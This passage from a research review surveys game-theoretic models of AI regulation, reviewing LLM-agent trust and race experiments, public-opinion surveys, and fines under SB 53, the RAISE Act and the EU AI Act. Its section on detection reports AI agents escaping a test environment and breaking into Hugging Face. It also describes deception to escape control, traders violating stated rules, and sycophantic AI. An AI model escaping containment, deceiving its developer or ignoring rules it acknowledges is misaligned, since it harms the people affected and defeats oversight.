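Many of the results agreed with the equations. Commentators investigated when a correct report brought them enough reputation. When it brought none, a larger loss for wrong reports made them investigate more. GPT-4o's commentators investigated slightly more often than those of the other language models. Users always adopted, except that GPT-4o's users adopted slightly less in Model II when the reputational gain was high. Balabanova and colleagues attributed the high adoption to a risk factor of 0.2,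 at which users never lose by adopting. In Model I, regulators were always lax and developers were mostly safe. The results departed from the equations in Model II, where regulators were still mostly lax, though slightly less so with Mistral Large, and developers were less safe than predicted.

An agent that treats every other player's choice as a coin toss and picks the option with the higher average payoff would reproduce much of this pattern. With the usual values, a developer following this rule expects 1.0 from safe development and 0.4 from unsafe development in Model I, but 0.5 and 0.7 in Model II. It should therefore be safe in Model I and unsafe in Model II, as the LLM developers tended to be. A regulator in Model I doesn't need to average, because enforcing never earns it more than being lax.

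For regulators in Model II, the rule's prediction depends on the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, enforcing earns 1.1 on average and being lax earns 0.5, so the agents should have enforced. At a cost of 5, enforcing loses about 3.4. The regulator's payoffs in Balabanova and colleagues' example prompt imply a cost of 5, but their main evolutionary calculations used 0.5. If the LLM runs also used 5, full cooperation would not have been stable in Model II, and lax regulators would hardly depart from theory.

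However, the coin-toss rule fails in the three-role game. It predicts unsafe developers and lax regulators under unconditional trust without a catch reward, but both models leaned towards full cooperation. A settled attitude towards regulation does not easily explain why the same two models avoided a losing action in one experiment and chose one in the other.

### Attitudes, arithmetic or wording

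The paper on the three-role experiment suggests that LLM users trust regulators less because regulators have a poor reputation in the models' training texts. It says that training may have biased the agents towards distrust of institutions, or may have taught them something true that the equations leave out, in which case the equations describe a best case. It also mentions that language models are weak at arithmetic and may be sensitive to particular entries in the payoff table.

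Prior knowledge affects how LLM agents play. Buscemi and colleagues collected 72,000 decisions from four models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game in five languages. The agents' cooperation differed between languages even though the payoffs were the same. When one player had the identity of Adolf Hitler and the other that of Mahatma Gandhi, the first consistently betrayed the second, which consistently cooperated. The agents also responded to payoffs, cooperating more in a milder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a harsher one.

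Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested whether an agent could follow an AI race before they interpreted its choices. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up a one-round payoff correctly. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. When it was shown verified arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 52% to 76%. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are much larger, so their scores can't be inferred from these. The test does show that an agent can know the rules and still fail to apply them, and neither trust experiment reported checking for this.

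Better arithmetic can also change an agent's choices. In the race, a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice raised the share of unsafe choices from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference built up in later rounds. A model may therefore seem cautious partly because it has not calculated what it loses by choosing safely.

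Pham and colleagues also found that arbitrary labels mattered. They replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and put the same game into several stories. Choices differed from those in an abstract version in six of the stories when P meant safe, but in none when Q meant safe. However, the agent had failed the comprehension test for this version, and the letters were not fully balanced across runs. In the trust experiment with commentators, Option A was the cooperative choice for every role, so a model with a slight preference for the first option would look cooperative in every role.

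Descriptions of the players can have a similar effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) has language models act as the strategy teams of AI companies that divide their effort among research, safety and product. One company's profile describes it as a frontier lab with a "safety-research thesis". If its agent devotes much of its effort to safety, the profile could explain that choice even if the agent did no strategic reasoning.

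A few changes to the trust experiments would separate the explanations:

- Swapping Option A and Option B should change nothing if the agents go by payoffs or by attitudes to regulation. Any difference is an effect of wording.
- Replacing "regulator" and "developer" with "player 1" and "player 2" removes most of the attitudes and leaves the arithmetic as it was.
- Making enforcement profitable in every line of the table, with the same story, should turn all regulators into enforcers. If they were already enforcing at a loss, or are still lax after the change, they aren't following the payoffs.
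- Asking each agent to calculate its payoffs before it chooses shows whether mistakes in arithmetic account for the rest.

Researchers could also measure attitudes directly. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures a model's built-in expectation of how far a player will repay trust, by adapting a procedure that builds a chain of the model's answers until they settle on that expectation. Repeating the procedure with a regulator in place of an anonymous player would show whether GPT-4o and Mistral Large start with different expectations of regulators.

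### Could the models have known the answer?

The paper on the three-role experiment argued that the models could not have learned the game's solution in training because the game was not a standard one. It added that models in earlier experiments with classic games may have repeated answers they had learned in training.

The game's novelty is weaker protection than this suggests. The preprint by Alalawi and colleagues, including the payoff table and results, had been public since 2024. More importantly, a model can recognise parts of a game it has never seen. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and described the consequences in words instead of numbers. The models cooperated about as much as before and, when asked, identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The three-role game contains the inspection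 game, which is also a textbook game.

The results are better evidence against memorised answers. A model that had learned the preprint's findings would have produced full cooperation under conditional trust when enforcement costs were low and no adoption when they were high. GPT-4o matched the first finding and Mistral Large the second, but neither matched both. This makes recall of the published solution unlikely, although the models could still have relied on patterns learned from more familiar games.

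### Newer models in an AI race

The race that Pham and colleagues studied is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models. Like the race model of Han and colleagues, it has developers but no users or regulators. In each round, two companies choose between safe development and unsafe development, which is 1.5 times as fast and also has a higher payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. The probability of that loss is the share of rounds in which the leader was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum is 60%, a winner that was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

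In an evolutionary model of this race, 99.2% of choices are unsafe at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. Qwen showed no similar drop. When the story was about technology companies, it never chose the unsafe option at any risk level. People did not follow the model closely either. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with human players and found no clear difference between the medium and high risk conditions.

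The larger models differed greatly from one another. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the share of players who played the whole race most like a "cautious starter", one of four types that Pham and colleagues derived from the human data.

| Players | Unsafe choices | Cautious starters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
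| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

The spread from 17% to 83% shows that the choice of model can matter more than any policy variable in the game. The disagreement between GPT-4o and Mistral Large was therefore not unique to 2024. Models from the same company can also disagree, as the two GPT models do.

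Personalities had strong and sensible effects here. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it made unsafe choices 6% of the time if its executive was risk-averse and 63% of the time if the executive was risk-seeking. With a cautious personality or none, the agent took more risks when it was behind than when it led, but a bold personality reversed this.

Studies of other games have found similar results. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The same instructions to be rational changed the behaviour of different model families in opposite directions, and the families also differed in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner. The FAIRGAME prompt includes a similar instruction for every agent to maximise its rewards, which could explain part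 of the difference between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found what its title states. This is awkward for the trust game, whose central question is whether three parties can sustain cooperation, because cooperation is where the choice of model affects the results most.

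### Agents that copy one another

Experiments with real imitation among LLM agents exist, but for other games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each simulated user chooses a language model and either a collective or a selfish attitude. Their agents play in groups of 4 or 64, and less successful users then imitate more successful ones. The copying is moderately selective, with a selection strength of 1, compared with 0.1 in the work of Alalawi and colleagues. Users also occasionally switch to a random model or attitude. In all three games, Gemini agents with the collective attitude cooperated less than Claude and GPT agents with the same attitude.

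Here selection acts on the choice of model, which seems a realistic way for evolution to affect AI governance. If auditors using a lenient model earned more than those using a strict one, leniency could spread through purchasing decisions without anyone intending it.

Another approach is to measure how well different LLM agents do against one another and put the payoffs into the replicator equations. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) does this for games in which each player submits a program that others can read. It starts with equal shares of three types of agent with different objectives. In one game, a single type tends to take over from almost any starting mix. The same method would suit the trust game, where researchers could measure each language model's payoff as a regulator or developer and then let the models with higher payoffs spread.

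Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves each player's best choice unchanged, but in a population that copies by the Fermi rule, it has the same effect as making selection ten times as strong. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that LLM agents also respond to payoff scaling. According to Pham and colleagues, a study of payoff scaling found that cooperation among LLM agents could move in the opposite direction from the evolutionary prediction.

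### As stand-ins for people

There is little data on how users, firms and agencies respond to different kinds of AI regulation, so one use of language models in the trust game is to predict what people would do. Another is to predict what AI agents would do if they took on some of these roles. *BehaviorBench* (2026) treats simulating a human subject and deciding on one's own behalf as distinct tasks. The trust experiments tested the second, because they gave each agent a role and told it to maximise its rewards. The team still used the results to draw conclusions about people and institutions, and advised real regulators to keep costs manageable and show that they are dependable.

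The race data give a reason not to take this step. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did on average (54% against 56%), but more than half of its races fitted none of the eleven common patterns that Pham and colleagues found. People showed all eleven patterns, whereas Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

The reasons for the choices also differed. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next, while the best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, although it was unsafe less than half as often.

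The lack of variety in language models' choices is a serious defect for an evolutionary model, because a few users who check or regulators who enforce can decide whether a population moves to full cooperation. If a language model nearly always makes the same choice, a thousand runs would contain almost none of these players, even if the average were right.

More capable models may not be better stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites findings that more capable models play closer to the game-theoretic solution and further from how people play. People reason to different depths, so a good stand-in has to reproduce that variation and not only the best answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models compute the rational choice but leave out people's systematic deviation from it. On this view, models can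 replace people only where that deviation is small.

We don't know whether it is small in the trust game. It may be small for a firm that compares a fine with the cost of compliance, but that seems less likely for users deciding whether to trust an institution. Mistral Large's refusals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that language models compute only the rational choice, though it is an older model and had no chance to reason before answering.

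### As regulators, developers and advisers

Predicting how AI agents will behave requires testing the models that organisations will actually use, in conditions like those they will meet, but the models need not resemble people. Such predictions are starting to matter in practice. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists commercial agents that track changes in regulation, verify compliance and automate risk analysis. The paper on the three-role experiment warned against automating governance in this way. Its results give some grounds for caution, because whether an LLM regulator enforced the rules depended on which model it was and how many rounds it played.

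Effective enforcement also depends on detecting violations. In the trust game, an enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts. *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of financial markets, uses LLM agents as both traders and monitors for violations. The best LLM monitors did worse than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples and given the same evidence. *ReguSim* also separates an agent's stated reasoning from its actions, because a trader may correctly mention a restriction on selling shares and then sell them anyway. An LLM regulator that always chose "enforce" could therefore still let many unsafe products through, and its explanations would be poor evidence that it was catching them.

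Using 5 to 10 test scenarios per model, Za and colleagues forecast behaviour in new scenarios with an average $R^2$ of 0.51, which means that the forecasts accounted for about half of the variation. Such forecasts can help an agency compare models before choosing one, but they leave much of the models' behaviour unpredicted. They may also become outdated quickly. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) points out that each new model adds strategies that a regulator did not plan for, even if its developer never had that market in mind.

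Using one model on both sides creates a different problem. Za and colleagues found that agents cooperated with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if they expected the stranger's choices to be correlated with their own. If a regulator's agent and a developer's agent ran on the same model, they might therefore coordinate more easily than two independent organisations. This could help both settle on safety, or on lax enforcement to save the cost. The trust experiments had one model play all the roles, but they did not vary whether the agents knew this.

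Users may also rely on language models for advice. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models people who consult an LLM about others' reputations and adopt its opinion completely, while their strategies spread by imitation. If users of AI products did the same, a single assistant's view of a regulator would replace thousands of separate judgements. If that view were correct, it would almost immediately produce enough discerning users to make enforcement worthwhile for regulators, but a wrong view could end adoption just as quickly.

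People may also behave differently when they know the other player is an AI. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* reproduces the abstract of a laboratory experiment with real payments, in which players picked numbers and had to anticipate one another's choices. Players chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, and more of them chose zero, the game-theoretic solution. According to the paper's title, they expected LLM opponents to be rational and cooperative. If developers expected the same of an automated regulator, they might comply more readily than its rate of enforcement would justify, at least until they had some experience with it.

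## Surveys and experiments with people

Conditional trust can discipline regulators only if enough real users adopt AI because they believe a regulator enforces the rules, and stop when they learn that it doesn't. Surveys can show whether people with more confidence in regulation use AI more. Researchers have to change that confidence in an experiment to find out whether it is the reason people use AI more.

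### Widespread use without trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Pew Research Center (2026) and YouGov (2026) polled Americans in February 2026. Their questions were different, but they also found widespread use of AI alongside low trust in it.

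| Survey | Sample | Trust or confidence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | over 48,000 people, 47 countries | 46% are willing to trust AI, 35% are unwilling, 19% are neither | 66% use AI intentionally at least every few months |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults | 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly | 49% use chatbots |
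| YouGov | US adults | 58% trust AI little or not at all | 63% have used AI, 23% use it regularly |

Some people must therefore be using AI that they don't trust. In the 47-country survey, at least a fifth of respondents did so, even assuming that everyone who trusted AI also used it. In YouGov's poll, at least 21% had used AI but trusted it little or not at all. Similarly, two thirds of American adults under 30 use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, while Gallup (2026) found that 47% of this age group think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

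Use of chatbots can also rise while confidence in regulation falls. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 62% to 67%. Pew changed its question about use between the two surveys. The 2024 version counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, so the real increase in use may be larger.

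Adoption is therefore a poor measure of trust. In the basic three-population game, all these reluctant users would count as trusting, and a lax regulator would keep the income from their adoption.

### Distrusted but useful

This finding conflicts more with the terms the models use than with their payoffs. In the basic game, people who benefit even from unsafe AI ($\varepsilon$ above zero) adopt it regardless of what they think of developers and regulators.

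People's opinions fit this explanation fairly well. In the 47-country survey, 65% thought AI was technically able to provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought it was safe and ethically sound. Among the chatbot users that Pew Research Center surveyed, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Yet 71% of all adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

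These answers don't show that $\varepsilon$ is above zero, because people rarely know whether the product they use is safe. Widespread use suggests only that people expect to gain on average, and they could expect this even with $\varepsilon=-0.5$ if they believed most developers were safe. People may also overlook harm that appears late or falls on others.

### Does confidence in regulation increase use?

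In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 43% of respondents agreed that current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI use safe. This belief had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in AI and 0.45 with use of AI. In a statistical model of trust, institutional factors had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks.

This is the best survey evidence for conditional trust, but it has weaknesses. The institutional factor combines belief in safeguards with confidence in universities, companies and governments to develop and use AI well, so its weight cannot be attributed to regulators alone. Income may also explain part of the correlation with use. Among people with high incomes, 69% considered regulation sufficient and over 80% used AI regularly, compared with 28% and less than 50% among people with low incomes.

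83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so at least a quarter of respondents must have considered the rules adequate without knowing of any. Their answers probably reflected a general confidence in institutions. In the Czech Republic, which is subject to the European Union's AI Act, only 5% were aware of any AI regulation, and discerning users need to know much more than that a law exists.

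Comparisons between countries have similar problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. In the 47-country survey, people in emerging economies were more likely than people in advanced economies to consider regulation adequate (55% against 37%) and to use AI regularly (80% against 58%). But they were also more likely to have had training in AI (50% against 32%), which could explain some of the difference in use. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, belief that regulation was adequate did not change, although AI use grew rapidly over that period.

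In the United States in 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, but they used chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 49%). If most people were discerning, Republicans should have used chatbots noticeably more.

In the models, however, a discerning minority can sustain enforcement. With the usual values, 12.5% can be enough. If only that share of Americans were discerning, a 13-point gap in confidence would produce a gap of only 1.6 points in chatbot use. The poll could not have detected this, because the sampling error for the difference between the parties is about 3 points. It also did not adjust the comparison for age or income, which strongly affect use.

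If regulators are lax, any discerning users will be among the people who don't use AI. Pew Research Center asked these people for their reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason for |
|---|---|
| not interested | 60% |
| concerned about personal information | 54% |
| don't trust them to be accurate | 45% |
| don't know how to use them | 29% |
| others would judge them | 3% |

The list did not include weak regulation, but effective rules could in principle address privacy worries. About 28% of all adults are non-users who gave privacy as a major reason, so better privacy enforcement could win over roughly that share at most.

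Suppose that the 49% who already use chatbots would do so under any regulator. The models' usual payoffs then imply that regulators do better by enforcing if discerning users make up more than 12.5% of the population when all developers are safe, or about 21% when all are unsafe. The upper limit of 28% exceeds both thresholds, so the poll doesn't rule out there being enough discerning users. The true share is probably well below 28%, because many of the people counted in that figure may also have no interest in chatbots.

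### What people say would change their minds

In the 47-country survey, 84% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use, and 74% said the same about assurance by an independent third party, the lowest share for any of the eight safeguards listed. That is slightly discouraging for private auditors, although the difference may partly reflect how familiar people are with auditing.

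*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported British polls by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that employs Parker and favours stronger regulation. In 2024, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 percentage points from 2022/3. In a later poll of 1,928 adults, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Parker also reported that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. A regulator with a reputation for favouring industry would struggle to win over discerning users even if it enforced the rules.

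Such answers are weak evidence about behaviour because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. In the 47-country survey, between 82% and 86% endorsed each of the other seven safeguards, including staff training and a right to keep one's data out of the system. People may approve of anything that sounds responsible. A survey that made them choose between a convenient unregulated product and a less convenient regulated one would be more informative.

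Organisations may be more discerning than individuals about whether AI is regulated. Parker cited research by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. According to Parker, many police forces also lacked the confidence to adopt newer biometric technology without a legal framework. Doctors and police forces may have to answer for harm to patients or suspects, so they have a reason to care about regulation that private chatbot users don't. Because this evidence concerns stated reasons and the absence of rules, it does not show that these organisations would stop using AI if a regulator stopped enforcing existing rules.

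### Experiments with labels and information

Experiments can test whether information changes trust and whether a change in trust affects behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. The 2,610 participants saw no label or one of three warnings. The mildest said only that the system was an AI, another disclosed that it was sycophantic, and the most severe described the impact of sycophancy.

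The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11 each. They also lowered people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15 and 0.11. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 means a random person who saw the label would give a lower answer than a random person who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels had little effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

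In the models where users follow media reports or check developers, a developer loses most of its sales after a warning that its product is unsafe. With the labels in this experiment, the developer would probably have lost very few. However, the AI may not have left its users worse off in any way they could notice, and a warning about a more obvious danger might work better.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Developers can call their products trustworthy for free, so this is a small example of how they could gain a good reputation without good conduct.

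*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on certificates for automated investment advisers, cites mixed evidence on whether labels raise trust. Some studies, including one of AI certification labels, found no effect, while quality seals for online shops did raise trust. The paper also describes the idea that labels raise trust in systems that seem untrustworthy but add nothing past a tipping point, once a system seems trustworthy enough. If this is right, a regulator's certificate would help most with new or suspect products, and an established developer would gain little from it.

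General reassurance seems to do even less. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, Kleizen and colleagues ran an online experiment in Belgium on government use of AI. Information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Their privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI were better predictors.

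None of these experiments told one group that a regulator was enforcing its rules and another that it was not, and then let both decide whether to use a product. They therefore do not test the central assumption of conditional trust, and the conflicting results from language models cannot replace such a test.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested developers' choices more directly by recruiting people online to play the race that Pham and colleagues studied with language models. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, two safe players earned 1 each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The final prize of 100 was worth £2.

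As in the version for language models, a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%. For players who care only about their earnings, starting with an unsafe choice is an equilibrium strategy when the maximum is 10% or 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

Real players did not follow this pattern. They made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% conditions, and 64% of the time in the 10% condition. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% conditions, and found no difference. They added the 10% condition later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically clear.

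In the three-population model, a fine only slightly above the safety cost eventually makes all developers safe if regulators always enforce. People in this experiment barely responded to a much larger change in the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's penalty was uncertain, came at the end and applied only to winners. People might respond more to a fine they were sure to pay after each violation.

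The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In an unplanned analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Part of this association may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway. In their planned statistical model, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

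The evidence that falling behind makes people choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe choice if both players had just made safe ones, but this result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to make another.

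If developers respond to their rivals, the three-population model leaves out an important influence. One firm's lapse could then spread to others before regulators react. Developers might be imitating a rival that earns more, as evolutionary models assume, or trying to avoid losing the race. The experiment cannot distinguish these motives because unsafe players both earned more per round and moved faster.

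Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the players' choices. They assumed that players tried a random strategy 5% of the time, and found that a selection strength of 0.01 gave the best fit. At that strength, a player whose peer earned 50 more (half the prize) would copy the peer about 62% of the time. Many of the trust models assume that random trials are rare, which fits poorly with such noisy behaviour. However, the fit used choices from only three conditions, and people playing for £2 may experiment more freely than firms.

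Nobody in this experiment played a user or a regulator, and none of the other studies put people in the regulator's role, so these studies provide no evidence on whether regulators enforce in order to keep their adoption income. Adding both roles to the race would test this. Users could see each regulator's record in one group but not in another. With the usual payoffs and enough discerning users at the start, the models predict that enforcement will survive in the first group and die out in the second. Charging users in a third group a small fee to see the record would show whether they pay for it themselves or leave that to others.

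## Observations of real AI regulators and users

The models' payoffs are illustrative, but real fines, budgets and public records can show whether the proportions that the results depend on are roughly realistic. This comparison gives only orders of magnitude, and it does not test the models because it cannot show how developers, regulators and users would change their behaviour if the fines or budgets changed.

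Most of the evidence comes from three laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### Fines and the cost of safety

The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation. Both states' fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The table compares these maximum fines with the revenue of a firm that earns $500 million a year and one that earns $10 billion.

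| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York, later violation | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| California, each violation | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| European Union | at least 3% | 3% |
| The models' usual values | 37.5% | 37.5% |

(The last row divides the usual fine of 1.5 by the 4 that a developer earns when a user adopts.)

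The models' results depend on whether the fine exceeds the cost of safety, and that cost is hard to find out. New York's required disclosure statement must list a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its spending on safety. Delay alone could cost more than the state fines. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $190 million a week. If an extra week of testing cost it 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose $1.9 million, almost twice the maximum fine for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine for the same firm is $300 million, which is more than a good deal of testing would cost.

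California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. New York then reduced its own limits from $10 million and $30 million, bringing them closer to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The state fines also punish different conduct from the fine in the models. A developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Publishing and reporting are cheap, so $1 million may well exceed the cost of complying. But a developer can build unsafe AI without breaking these rules if it writes an undemanding framework and follows it. The fine could even discourage firms from promising much in their frameworks.

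### The chance of being caught

Detection is automatic in the basic game, but it was not in the main incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

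OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to any state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all these conditions. A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

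The expected fine is proportional to the chance of punishment. Suppose safety costs the $10 billion firm an extra $30 million a year. The EU's maximum fine would deter the firm from skipping safety only if the chance of paying it exceeded 10% a year. A single $1 million fine would not deter the firm even if the fine were certain.

Detection could have been better under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no such requirement. It depends on companies to disclose their practices and on government to verify them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described this approach as a critical first step that still needs a stronger system of evaluation. Private groups do some of the checking. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing the risk assessments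 it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Losses other than the fine

Developers can lose much more under general law than under the AI statutes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

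The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation, so the total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation per misled user, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

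At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, and a coalition of 15 demanded answers about the July attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). With these risks included, the expected loss from unsafe development might exceed the safety cost, even though the state fines alone do not. But lawsuits take years and their outcomes are uncertain. People who played the AI race for money barely responded to an uncertain loss at the end, so a large but remote liability may deter firms less than its average cost suggests.

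The EU can also restrict an AI model's access to the market. Unlike the fine in the evolutionary models, this can keep an unsafe product away from users. A developer shut out of the market would lose income from those sales, much as an unsafe developer does when accurate media reports drive its customers away.

### Who pays the regulator

Conditional trust sustains enforcement if a regulator earns more from adoption than it spends on enforcement. The main public bodies do not seem to earn money from adoption. The EU budget funds the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation are part of government departments, so taxpayers fund them. Both test models but cannot fine developers.

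New York comes closest to linking a regulator's income to the industry. Large developers must each pay a proportionate share of the state's operating expenses for administering the RAISE Act. If enough people use AI, more firms pass the $500 million threshold and have to contribute. However, the total covers only those expenses and does not rise with use.

In the model, this arrangement repays the enforcement cost of 0.5 to a regulator that enforces and gives nothing to one that does not, so both end up with zero. A small additional cost, such as a difficult lawsuit that the assessments did not cover, would then favour laxity, while a small reward would favour enforcement. This is better than the basic game, but it does not give the regulator a reason to enforce, as discerning users would.

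Regulators' limited capacity is a separate problem. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). New York has backed an AI research centre at Binghamton with $55 million, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. The centre will independently test the safety of the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026). Raising $55 million would take 55 maximum fines for first violations, so fines at this level could not finance serious testing.

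The private evaluators doing most of the public work on frontier AI do not sell certificates, so their income does not depend on adoption, contrary to the evolutionary models' assumption. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has relied mainly on donations. But it depends on developers for access, which could make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them.

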